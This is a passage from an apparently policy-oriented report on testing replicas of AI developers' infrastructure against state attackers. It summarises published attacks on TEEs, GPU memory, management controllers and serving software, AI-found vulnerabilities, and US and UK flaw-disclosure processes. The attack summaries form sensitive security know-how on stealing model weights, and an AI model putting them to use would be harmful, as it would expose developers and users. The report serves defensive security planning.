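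That author, Shashank Joshi, doesn't seem to have said so. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* quotes a post in which he wrote that it would be a mistake to read Warner's words literally, and that the result "surely depends" on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions". This reads as an informed guess and doesn't mention a simulation. Tom's Hardware also dates the test to 11 June, the day of Warner's hearing. No official appears to have cleared up the question since.

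If the targets were working networks, the agencies attacked their own systems in a way they would hesitate to attack a private company's. That would make sense, because Mythos is a well-known commercial model and the people running classified networks have clearances. If the targets were copies, the exercise would be an important precedent for replica tests, because the government would have copied some of its most sensitive systems and found the results worth reporting to a senator. For now, it is safer to treat the exercise only as evidence that an AI model can quickly find flaws in systems whose owners take security very seriously.

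## Public laboratory attacks on AI servers, chips and serving software

University researchers and security companies regularly attack the components of AI servers without clearances or secret tools, and publish their findings. Their results from 2025 and 2026 cover most of the stack. An agency planning a replica test could use them to judge how far ordinary methods would get before it had to risk anything classified.

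### Confidential computing and attestation

A company that rents servers normally has to trust whoever runs them, because an administrator who controls the operating system can read everything in memory. Confidential computing tries to remove that need by having the processor encrypt the memory of a protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and stop the rest of the machine from reading it. Intel and AMD sell server processors that can protect a whole virtual machine this way, and Nvidia has extended the protection to GPUs.

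Remote attestation lets the owner of a secret check that a TEE is genuine before sending the secret to it. The processor computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software in the TEE and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The owner then checks the signature and the fingerprint. An AI developer could store its weights in encrypted form and have a key server release the decryption key only to machines that pass this check. An attacker who extracted a signing key from a processor could then fake the check and obtain the decryption key.

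Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted such a key. They built an interposer, a device that sits between a processor and its memory and records the data passing between them. Using second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons, they kept the cost below $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of around $170,000 for this kind of equipment. They also needed physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which a dishonest operator would have.

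The recorded data was encrypted, but Intel's server processors encrypt a given value at a given memory address the same way every time. The researchers matched encrypted values to known ones and recovered the key from a single signing operation, on a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They could then sign attestation reports for software that had no protection. They also passed off the attestation of an Nvidia GPU in another computer as their own. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes.

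Neither manufacturer will fix this. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel lists three recent generations of its server processors as affected and says that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigation in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel has also indicated that it can't change the encryption on current processors with an update. It chose the weaker encryption method so that TEEs could use up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes, and an AI server needs that memory.

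Guards at the developer's door don't prevent a foreign intelligence service from buying the same type of server, extracting its key at home, and using the key to impersonate a protected machine once it has a foothold in the developer's network. The developer can prevent this by accepting only processors on a list of those it knows it owns, an approach that Chuang and colleagues describe as more restrictive and that some operators are now adopting. A replica test could check whether the developer's key server enforces the list by presenting it with a valid key from an unlisted processor. The list doesn't protect against an insider who can attach a probe to a listed machine, or against a cloud company's technician if the developer rents its servers.

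### Bit flips in GPU memory

Rowhammer is an attack in which a program accesses certain rows of memory cells so often that neighbouring cells lose charge and some of their bits flip. Researchers have known for over a decade that it works on the memory of ordinary processors. *GPUHammer* (2025) reported the first success on Nvidia GPUs. The flipped bits cut the accuracy of AI models by up to 80%, which is sabotage rather than theft. Nvidia recommended switching on error-correcting code (ECC), which repairs single flipped bits.

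Other researchers then used bit flips to corrupt a GPU's page tables, which record where each program's memory is, and took control of the whole computer. ECC still stopped these attacks because they produced so few flips. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000, a workstation card on which *GPUHammer* had produced about 16. At that rate, two or three flips sometimes land so close together that ECC can't repair them.

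With error-correcting code (ECC) memory protection on, the researchers started as an ordinary user who could run programs on the card and gained full control of the host computer. They took four days to find suitable memory cells and under two minutes to carry out the attack. Most of the usable errors worked only if the computer's IOMMU, which limits the memory a device can reach, was off. One rare error, in which three bits flipped, worked with the IOMMU on.

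Lin and colleagues told Nvidia and the major cloud companies about their findings in April 2026. Nvidia asked them to wait until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice. A lasting fix would probably need stronger error correction or new hardware protections. For existing cards, Lin and colleagues suggest that administrators watch for sudden rises in memory errors.

All four vulnerable cards were from one generation and used a type of memory called GDDR6. The attack failed on the tested cards with HBM, the stacked memory in the accelerators that train and run the largest models, so it isn't evidence that a frontier developer's cluster is vulnerable. Laboratory results can also go out of date quickly. A laboratory that reported in July 2025 that ECC stopped the attack would have been right, but nine months later Nvidia had a report showing how to defeat ECC.

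### Management controllers

In March 2025, Eclypsium, an American firmware security company, disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, the management-controller firmware that AMI supplies to many server makers. An attacker who could reach the controller over the network could take it over without a password. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. Eclypsium confirmed it on several makers' servers, including HPE's Cray XD670, an AI machine with eight GPUs. AMI had already released a patch, but each server maker still had to build it into its own firmware, and each customer had to install it. In June, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers had used. It was the first management-controller flaw in the catalogue.

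Six months after Eclypsium's disclosure, another firmware company, Binarly, reported two ways to install altered firmware on Supermicro's management controllers. Both required administrator access to the controller. One got around a patch Supermicro had issued in January for a flaw found by Nvidia's researchers. The other bypassed the hardware check that is supposed to reject altered firmware when the controller starts. Supermicro issued further updates.

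In the earlier example of an attack on a GPU server, the AMI flaw would have let the team take over the management controller. The Supermicro flaws show that a firmware check can also fail. Neither required a classified tool, but the flaws were in different products, so an attacker couldn't simply combine them.

### Containers and serving programs

AI companies usually run each program in a container, which packages the program with its files and separates it from other programs on the same machine. All the containers on a machine share one operating system, so a flaw in the software that manages them can undo the separation.

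In July 2025, the cloud security company Wiz disclosed such a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. Anyone who could run a container they had built on an affected machine could take full control of the machine. On a shared cloud server, that meant access to other customers' data and models. Nvidia released a fix the same month. It had needed two attempts to fix an earlier escape in the same toolkit.

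A month later, Wiz described three flaws in Nvidia's serving program, Triton Inference Server. An attacker without an account could combine them to take over the server remotely, then copy the models or change their answers. Wiz had reported the flaws in May, and Nvidia released a corrected version in August.

The Triton attack comes closer than any other result here to stealing weights from outside, since the attacker needs no prior access to the system. But a frontier developer may well have written its own serving program, in which case the finding doesn't apply. Outside researchers can't examine a private program unless the developer gives it to them, which is a better argument for a replica test than any flaw in a public product.

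From mid-May to mid-July 2025, Nvidia knew about both the container escape and the Triton flaws and had fixed neither. An outsider who got into a container through Triton would still have had to start a new container to use the container escape and reach the whole machine. Whether control of a running serving program allows that depends on how the developer has set up its deployment system, so a laboratory would have to copy that system too to find out.

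### Commercial reviews of firmware

Most of these researchers chose their own targets, so their work leaves gaps. The Open Compute Project, through which data-centre companies share hardware designs, runs a more systematic programme called Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.). It is the closest commercial counterpart to a government test of single parts. The project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* lists processors, GPUs, network controllers and storage devices among the equipment whose firmware needs review.

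Large data-centre companies already commissioned reviews of the parts they bought, but Microsoft says each review usually benefited only the company that ordered it. Microsoft and Google helped set up S.A.F.E. so that one review could serve many buyers. An approved security firm examines a device's firmware and writes a short report, which appears beside the product on the Open Compute Project's online marketplace. The report includes the reviewed firmware's cryptographic fingerprint, so buyers can check whether they have the same version.

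Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, stress that the review does not pass or fail products. It assures buyers only that someone examined the firmware using a common method. This makes the result harder to misuse in advertising than the old C2 rating, but buyers have to read the report to learn how good the firmware is.

One early review covered Caliptra, an open-source design for the part of a chip that checks firmware at start-up and provides evidence of its integrity during attestation. The security company NCC Group carried out the review and had also helped write the scheme's testing methods.

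These firms work with the manufacturer and concentrate on firmware. They don't examine how a particular developer has configured the device, and nobody expects them to spend a year and several million dollars on one network card. A government laboratory could read their reports first to avoid repeating their work. It could also write short reports like theirs, each tied to an exact firmware version, which wouldn't reveal whose servers the agency had tested.

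### What AI models have found since April 2026

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let selected organisations search their own software for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview. The same model also found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. The first partners included Nvidia, Broadcom, Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (Anthropic, 2026), so several companies that build AI hardware could use the model on code that outside researchers never see. Anthropic itself used the model to scan open-source projects.

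The published counts measure different things:

| What the count covers | Date of count | Flaws | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws rated high or critical that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects | 22 May | 530 | 75 |
| All findings on Anthropic's list for open-source projects, including unconfirmed ones | 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |
| Verified flaws found by partners from April to July and by Anthropic from April to October | 6 October | About 134,500 | More than 9,300 |

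The May figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The November figures come from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the October total and says more than 33,000 of those flaws were rated high or critical. The number of patches comes from Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, which says only 33 organisations supplied data. Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

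People disagree about how many of these flaws matter. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of the open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed that about 91% were real, but only 62% were high or critical. Of 34 published reports about curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, its maintainers rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, criticized Anthropic for withholding the details and rejected the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do.

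VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have used only 2 of the 442 officially catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. That is weak evidence about states, whose best operations rarely become public. But the partners' figure of 129,000 is just as hard for outsiders to assess, because it comes from a survey and most of the flaws are in private code.

More importantly for a replica test, the published counts don't show how many flaws were in GPU drivers, firmware or serving software. The best-documented examples are in ordinary software, such as the 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in one version of its Firefox browser. In an example closer to hardware, Mythos Preview built a working attack on wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices. The attack would have let someone forge security certificates. Nobody has published a comparable result for the firmware inside an accelerator.

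Different searchers also seem to be finding the same flaws more often. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will make serious flaws public after 30 days instead of 90, partly because another model is increasingly likely to find them. Duplicates on Anthropic's list rose from 2 in early September to more than 1,600 in early November. VulnCheck had warned that other people would find and fix the flaws first, but some duplicates could also be flaws that Anthropic's scans reported twice. If rediscovery is becoming common, some of the flaws that agencies keep secret will become public too.

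A government laboratory could use the same models, since Anthropic's vetting scheme for security professionals is open to government red teams. Help Net Security reports that in a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on simulated attacks, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts by an unapproved user, while a user with red-team access completed 34 of 50. But the scheme generally requires users' data to be kept so that Anthropic can look for misuse. A sealed laboratory can't send its data to an outside company, so it would need a copy of the model inside the building. Unless that model was freely downloadable, its weights would be the kind that the test is meant to protect.

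### What a classified laboratory would add

Public researchers have already carried out some attacks that people tend to assume only states can. University teams defeated protections that Intel, AMD and Nvidia sold or recommended, and one team did so for less than a hundredth of the price that earlier work had suggested. Public and government research also overlap. A grant programme run with the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency, helped pay for *GPUHammer*.

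An agency should therefore attack a replica with public methods and AI models first. If these attacks reach the weights, the developer has a flaw to fix, and the agency has kept its own tools secret. Many developers' systems might fail at this stage, before a classified test is needed.

But a published attack usually has to work only once, on a machine the researchers control, while a spy has to make it work on a machine he can't see, without setting off an alarm. With ECC on, the attack by Lin and colleagues caused about one GPU crash an hour while they were searching for usable errors. The card also counts the errors it corrects, so an attentive administrator might notice a problem long before the attack succeeded. Turning such a demonstration into a quiet, reliable tool takes a lot of engineering that earns researchers little credit. A state's OC5 budget presumably pays for that engineering,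 so a flaw that is a minor worry as a published demonstration can be a serious one once an agency has worked on it.

Physical equipment matters most for attacking the accelerators. HBM sits in the same package as the processor, so nobody can insert an interposer between them the way Chuang and colleagues did with ordinary server memory. An attacker would probably have to open the package and probe very small connections without destroying them, and a state can afford to ruin many expensive chips while learning how. Chuang and colleagues got around Nvidia's protection by forging reports, so they did not need to read the GPU's memory. An agency that could read it would be testing the barrier the SL5 draft relies on most.

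Agencies may also have experience with implants, hardware that an attacker secretly adds to equipment before delivery. A government laboratory could put one in a replica server and see whether the developer's delivery checks detect it. University researchers could build a simple implant for the same test, but they would have to guess what a foreign intelligence service's implant looks like.

Manufacturers' secrets are a weaker reason for classification. Nvidia doesn't publish its ECC design, so Lin and colleagues had to infer it from error counts and small timing differences. They also lacked the laboratory equipment that researchers have used on ordinary memory. They could test ECC on only one of their four cards because the cloud provider that owned the other three didn't let them turn it on. A civilian national laboratory with a modest budget and a confidentiality agreement with Nvidia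 could remove all these obstacles without secret tools.

That leaves unpublished flaws and the skill in using them, and the public can't judge how much they add. Comments by RAND's experts suggest that they add a lot, but the experts can't show their evidence. An agency could measure the difference on a replica. A team with only public tools and AI models would attack first. The laboratory would then restore the replica to its original state, and the agency's own team would attack from the same starting point. If both teams got through the same layers, the agency would have little reason to keep risking classified tools on tests of that design. If only the agency's team reached the weights, developers would know that a clean result from a commercial tester is little evidence that a system can withstand a state's attack.

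## Whether flaws found with classified tools get fixed

If an agency's team reaches the weights after a team with public tools has failed, the developer will want to know how. The agency may not want to explain, because a fix has to be used outside the sealed laboratory where the attack took place, and anyone who studies the fix may work out which flaw the agency used. But if the agency explained nothing, the developer would be no safer after an expensive test.

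### From the laboratory to a patch

Suppose the team took over the replica's management controller using a flaw the manufacturer didn't know about. The agency would classify the finding, which American rules allow even though a private company makes the controller, because the government produced the information. The developer's engineers would need clearances to read it. The manufacturer would have to write the patch, and it may not employ anyone with a clearance.

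Whether a flaw gets fixed depends partly on how the team found it. If the team discovered it while testing the replica, the government hasn't yet decided whether to keep it secret. If an existing tool already exploited it, the government has probably chosen secrecy, and the developer would be asking officials to change their minds.

The agency may also have bought the flaw. Journalist Kim Zetter reports in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that sellers require a non-disclosure agreement if they want to sell the flaw to other customers too. Such purchases are common. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) cites Google's finding that commercial vendors with government customers were behind about half of the zero-days it caught attackers using in 2023 and 2024. An agency bound by such an agreement could end up showing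 a developer that its server fails without being able to tell anyone why.

If the agency discloses the flaw, the manufacturer sends a patch to its customers. Anyone with both the old and new firmware can compare them to see which instructions changed, which often reveals the flaw. Attackers routinely do this to exploit flaws that are already public, called n-days, because many customers install patches late. Google's analysts suspect that attackers now use AI to read patches and disclosure notices, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). In one case, a group exploited a flaw in a remote-support product within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week.

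The agency would lose more than the use of this one flaw. A foreign intelligence service that learned of the flaw could search its old network records for signs of past attacks and look for similar mistakes in the same code. But the patch wouldn't expose the software the agency installs after breaking in or its methods of avoiding alarms, so the agency could use these again with a different flaw.

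A foreign government might learn of the flaw before the patch exists. Since 2021, Chinese regulations have required companies that provide network products in China to report flaws in them to the government within 48 hours. Some companies that make AI servers and their parts do business there.

How much an agency gives up by reporting a flaw depends on who else uses the affected part. It gives up very little if the flaw is in a serving program that the developer wrote for itself, because the patch never leaves the developer's machines and no foreign target runs the program. An agency would most want to test management controllers, network cards and accelerators, but it gives up much more by reporting flaws in these parts because organisations all over the world use them.

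### The American process for deciding

The US government decides whether to disclose such flaws through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" are the competing interests of the agencies involved. The process began in 2010, but the government kept it secret until 2014. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zetter that until 2013 only the NSA reviewed flaws, and not in the way the charter required.

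The White House published a revised charter for deciding whether to disclose or use security flaws in November 2017, the year after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked secret NSA attack tools (Dark Reading, *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*, 2017). The charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosure unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

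A review board decides what to tell the developer about a flaw. It includes the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA, which attack foreign systems, and departments such as Homeland Security, Energy and Commerce, which mostly want American systems to be secure. The National Security Council oversees the board, but the NSA acts as its secretariat. If the NSA attacked the replica, it would also handle the paperwork for the board's decision.

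Zero Day sets out the timetable. The agency submits the flaw with a recommendation, and the secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies. They then have five days to say whether disclosure or secrecy would affect their work. If they can't agree, the board votes. If the decision is to disclose, the agency has seven business days to tell the vendor. When nobody objects, the vendor should therefore hear within about three weeks of the submission. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year, or within a business day of learning that criminals or foreign states are exploiting the flaw.

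The charter's questions for the board include how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, whether users would install a patch, and whether the agencies have another way to get the same intelligence. For an AI server, the first favours disclosure, because the United States has more AI servers than any other country. But a few foreign clusters might be such valuable targets that the intelligence agencies would argue hard for secrecy. The charter doesn't specify how to weigh wide use against intelligence value. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, doubts that anyone can do this reliably, since even Microsoft struggles to find out who has built its code into other products.

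Agencies don't have to submit a flaw to the board if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under a similar arrangement, though they must report it to the board's chair. The charter also doesn't count a badly configured device as a vulnerability, so the laboratory could report the developer's own configuration mistakes without waiting for a review.

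Officials used to say that the government disclosed more than 90% of the flaws it reviewed, but they gave no count. The only public count is in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. In the 2023 fiscal year, the government disclosed 39 flaws, of which 29 were new and 10 had come up for review in earlier years. The appendix doesn't include the number of flaws the board kept secret. It also doesn't include how many of the disclosed flaws vendors patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

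If 39 flaws were 90% of those reviewed, the board kept only about four secret that year. At that rate, it would have taken more than two years to accumulate the ten older flaws. Perhaps the board disclosed a large share of the flaws it had been keeping secret in 2023, or it had kept more in earlier years than the percentage suggests. The missing patch figures matter more to an AI developer, which needs to know whether disclosures lead to fixes.

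The law requires only the reports to Congress, so a president can change the rest of the process. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who used to advise CISA, told Zetter that he could easily imagine the Trump administration making secrecy the default. In *After the Flood* (September 2026), Healey and Daniel argue that the government has to change the process because AI is uncovering so many flaws.

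The administration has also created a separate clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, for flaws found by AI. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department (now officially the Department of War) manage the clearinghouse, which checks reports, removes duplicates and passes the flaws on to vendors. Participation is voluntary. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts say that the government promised too much but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

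### The British process

In November 2018, Britain published its own process for deciding whether to disclose flaws. Werner (2018) reported in *U.K. cybersecurity agency mounts transparency push* that the default is to disclose. GCHQ (2018) acknowledged that it keeps some flaws secret when it judges that doing so better serves national security.

In Britain, a proposal to keep a flaw secret goes to a technical panel, then to a board, and finally to the head of the NCSC, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*. The head of a defensive organisation therefore makes the final decision, whereas defensive agencies can be outvoted in the American process. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, so the difference may be smaller than it looks. The British process also has an outside watchdog, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office. Its page *The Equities Process*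 describes GCHQ's test as whether keeping the flaw secret has a clear and overriding benefit.

SecurityWeek noted that flaws outsiders report to the NCSC do not go through this process. A private firm that tested the same replica in Britain could therefore report a flaw without giving GCHQ the option of keeping it secret, unless GCHQ already knew about it.

### The Windows flaw of January 2020

In the best-known American disclosure, the NSA discovered that Windows 10 and recent versions of Windows Server didn't fully check some digital certificates, which prove who made a program or runs a website. An attacker could forge a certificate and make malicious software look as if it came from a trusted company. The NSA told Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 January 2020 and publicly credited the agency, something the NSA had not previously allowed.

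Researchers published working demonstrations within about two days. CISA gave federal civilian agencies ten business days to install the patch. Systems still unpatched when the demonstrations appeared were exposed to anyone who could copy them.

An intelligence agency would have found this flaw useful, so its disclosure is evidence that the NSA sometimes gives up valuable flaws. But the US government runs Windows on a huge number of computers, so it had an unusually strong reason to disclose this one. The NCSC has also reported a major flaw to Microsoft, according to Lawfare. Neither agency appears to have publicly said that attacking a replica of a company's systems led to a disclosure.

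### Ways to report a finding

Agencies can also tell a developer something without telling it everything. The American board may share information with selected organisations only, or use "indirect means" to let a vendor know. For a replica test, the realistic choices are these:

| Form of report | What the developer gets | What still leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | A reason to improve its defences, but no idea where | Whether the agency can break this design |
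| Recommended setting, without a reason | Protection, if it trusts the advice | Which part of the system has the problem |
| Briefing for cleared staff | An explanation, and the chance to design its own fix | Anything those employees give away through their work |
| Redesign that removes a whole class of flaw | Protection against this flaw and others like it, often years later | Very little, if the redesign makes sense for other reasons |
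| Disclosure after someone else finds the flaw | A full patch, but only after a period of exposure | Possibly that the agency already knew |

Even a bare pass or fail reveals useful information. If a foreign service learned that the NSA had failed to break a server, it would know which server to buy. Repeated tests reveal more. A developer that could replace half of the remaining suspect parts before each retest could trace a single flaw to one of 16 parts in four retests.

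The NSA has recommended an unexplained fix before. In 1993, the government published an NSA-designed algorithm for producing cryptographic fingerprints, and two years later it issued a slightly altered version, saying only that the change corrected a weakness. Academic researchers could compare the two versions, and in 1998 two of them published an attack that worked better against the original. The NSA's advice was good, and people who followed it were protected for several years before outsiders understood the reason.

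But the NSA also promoted a random-number generator that NIST made a standard in 2006. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the agency had put a backdoor in it, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. A developer that receives an unexplained setting from the NSA should consider both cases and at least check that the change doesn't weaken anything else. The replica would be a good place to do that.

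Briefings avoid this problem because the developer's cleared engineers can judge the reasoning themselves. But if they rewrite some code or restrict a network port, uncleared colleagues will ask why, and a spy among them could guess the real reason. The engineers also couldn't tell the manufacturer about a faulty controller, so they could only limit the damage, perhaps by cutting the controller off from most of the network. Other companies using the same controller would remain exposed.

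A redesign is easiest to explain when it is already publicly recommended. In 2022, for example, the NSA publicly advised programmers to use languages that prevent most memory errors. If a team broke a controller through a memory error, the agency could urge the manufacturer to rewrite the controller's firmware in such a language without mentioning the error. Rewriting firmware takes a long time, though.

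Waiting for someone else to find the flaw protects the tool best but gives the developer the least protection. In early 2017, the NSA reportedly warned Microsoft about a Windows flaw after losing control of a tool that exploited it. Microsoft released a patch in March, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, the WannaCry attack used the tool to disable computers around the world, many in organisations that hadn't installed the patch. If a foreign service had used a similar flaw to steal an AI model's weights, a later patch would not get them back.

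A full report is best for flaws in the developer's own code and settings. For a flaw in a shared part, a briefing for the developer's cleared staff would let the developer protect itself while the board decides whether to tell the manufacturer.

### The tester's conflict of interest

Chinese AI companies also use Nvidia accelerators, and probably some of the same controllers and network cards as their American competitors. An NSA team that breaks one of these parts on a replica may also have found a way into a Chinese cluster. If the manufacturer fixes the flaw, American model weights are safer, but the NSA may lose access to an important target. Helping the developer would then conflict with the agency's main work of gathering foreign intelligence.

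The agencies don't deny the conflict. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator when the charter came out, as arguing that the government needs some flaws to pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". The argument also applies to AI developers. The NSA might have to break into a foreign service's network to learn that the service had stolen a model's weights.

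Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, defended keeping attackers and defenders in one organisation. In ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*, he said that if the NCSC were independent, the intelligence agencies would still look for flaws, but the NCSC would be much less likely to see them or influence what happened to them. He is probably right, and a civilian laboratory testing AI servers on its own would have the same problem.

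His argument explains why defenders should take part in the decision, but outsiders still can't check how often the defenders win. The American board has no members from industry or the public. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the 2023 figures, complained to Zetter that nobody outside knows how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones. A developer might never learn that the government knew of a flaw in the developer's servers and had decided to keep it secret.

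The government could reduce the conflict by agreeing before a test that every flaw the team discovers on the replica will go to the manufacturer by a fixed date. Flaws that the agency's existing tools exploit would still go to the board, which would have to count the exposure of the developer's weights as a new reason to disclose. The agency could also leave any tool it would never give up out of the test. But a test without the agency's best tools would provide less evidence about OC5, and the developer wouldn't know what was missing.

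### Whether AI makes secrecy less valuable

An agency gives up less by disclosing a flaw that others will soon find anyway. In the past, others were slow to find such flaws. A 2017 RAND study of about 200 zero-days found that they lasted nearly seven years on average before becoming public, and that outsiders found about 6% of them each year. At that rate, if an agency keeps a flaw secret for three years, there is about an 84% chance that nobody else will find it in that time. If AI raised the annual rate to a hypothetical 50%, that chance would drop to about 13%.

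Rediscovery was apparently increasing even before the latest models. DeSombre Bernsen concluded in 2025 that governments "can almost never be sure" that nobody else has the capability they bought. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) says the security company Aisle has since reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher has already used Kimi K3, a freely downloadable model, to find new flaws.

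These examples are less conclusive than they sound. Reproducing a published flaw is much easier than discovering it, because the researcher knows where to look. The security company Xint says in a Federal News Network commentary, *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (2026), that it reproduced several of Mythos's findings and then found 12 more zero-days in the same programs. If old, widely used programs still contain that many unknown flaws, two searchers could each find many without finding the same ones.

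A rediscovered flaw also stays useful until somebody fixes it, and maintainers have yet to fix most of the findings on Anthropic's open-source list. An agency's tool would keep working while more outsiders learned of the flaw behind it. Rediscovery therefore strengthens the developer's case for disclosure more than it reduces what the agency would lose from disclosure.

Agencies also have more reason to hold on to zero-days when replacements are expensive, and according to DeSombre Bernsen, zero-days were becoming more difficult and expensive to exploit. AI may reverse this by helping agencies find new flaws cheaply. Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* quotes a person familiar with several agencies' thinking who said they want to use AI to find vulnerabilities. In the same article, Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of Cyber Command, predicted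 "a real equity conversation" about flaws that exist in both foreign and American networks.

So far, detected attacks have increased less than the number of known flaws. Google counted 5,045 newly disclosed flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Attackers' use of zero-days rose from 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, although Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports 22 for August. Google had not seen anyone use a zero-day against AI infrastructure. This is only mildly reassuring, because Google would probably miss the best state operations.

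AI has probably already reduced how much the agency loses by disclosing a flaw in ordinary software, including AI serving software. Google counted 212 newly disclosed flaws in AI serving software in the first eight months of 2026. The loss has probably fallen less for flaws in accelerators and their firmware, since outsiders can't easily get the code. Unfortunately, developers need the agency's help most with these parts.

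An agency could test whether others are likely to find a flaw by giving the replica's firmware to an AI model and asking it to look for flaws without hints. If the model finds the flaw in a few days, a foreign service probably could too, and the agency has little reason to keep it secret. The government could then report the model's finding to the manufacturer, perhaps through Gold Eagle. The patch would still make the agency's tool useless against updated machines, but it wouldn't reveal that the agency had ever had one.

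## What live networks, people and configurations add

A flaw in a product is only one way into a network. An intruder may instead find a password that an engineer left in a shared folder, or go unnoticed because nobody reads the alerts. A replica contains few of these other weaknesses, because a developer can't copy weaknesses it doesn't know about. The best public evidence on how much they matter comes from teams that the US government sends to attack working networks.

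### A federal agency's network

In 2023, CISA spent about eight months testing a large federal agency, without warning the agency's defenders for the first five. Its red team got in through a web server with a known flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months. The team took over that part of the network but couldn't get into the Windows part because it had no passwords that worked there.

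The team sent phishing emails, and one employee was deceived by them. The team then found a list of passwords that a former employee had left on an open file share. Two were for powerful accounts and hadn't changed in over eight years. The team used these to spread through the Windows network and eventually controlled all of it, including the most sensitive servers.

The agency had an identity-management product that blocked several common ways of reusing stolen logins, but nobody had enrolled those two accounts in it. A laboratory could have confirmed that the product worked without learning that the accounts were missing. Similarly, a rating for an evaluated configuration doesn't show whether an agency has set up the product that way.

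The agency's network also had trust relationships with other agencies' networks, which let users of one log in to another. The team used these to move through one partner's network into a second partner's, where it cracked a weak password and got into a machine. CISA notes that ordinary assessments rarely test such routes, because different organisations own the networks and their legal agreements make testing difficult. An AI developer that rents servers from a cloud company has a similar border between its own systems and the company's. A replica of the developer's cluster would probably end at that border, since the developer can't hand over the cloud company's login systems.

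After five months, when CISA told the defenders about this activity, they hadn't reported any of it. They missed it even when a bug in one of the team's tools sent 8 gigabytes of traffic in a single afternoon. At 8 gigabytes a day, an intruder would need 250 days to remove two terabytes of weights, and this team had gone unchallenged for about 150. Some system administrators had noticed odd behaviour and spent weeks investigating it, but the security centre didn't know they were doing so.

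### A critical-infrastructure operator

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a test of about three months that an American infrastructure operator requested. The testers sent tailored phishing emails to 13 people. One recipient ran two malicious files, but a defence the testers hadn't known about stopped both. A replica built from an incomplete list of parts might have lacked that defence, and the laboratory would then have reported a weakness that the real network didn't have.

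The team next found a web shell, a small program for controlling a server remotely, on an internet-facing server. It was probably left over from an earlier programme in which the operator had invited outsiders to look for flaws. The operator's security staff had warned managers about the server's outdated software, and the managers had accepted the risk. After one of the outsiders broke in, the staff installed a firewall but set it to record attacks without blocking them.

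From this server, the team could read a file store that held the home folders of hundreds of users. The store's software normally limits what a remote administrator can read, but the operator had switched that limit off for a few old systems. The folders contained 61 private keys, which Linux machines accept in place of passwords, and an unencrypted password for the Windows network. Two of the keys belonged to accounts that controlled hundreds of servers. About two weeks after breaking in, the team also controlled the Windows network.

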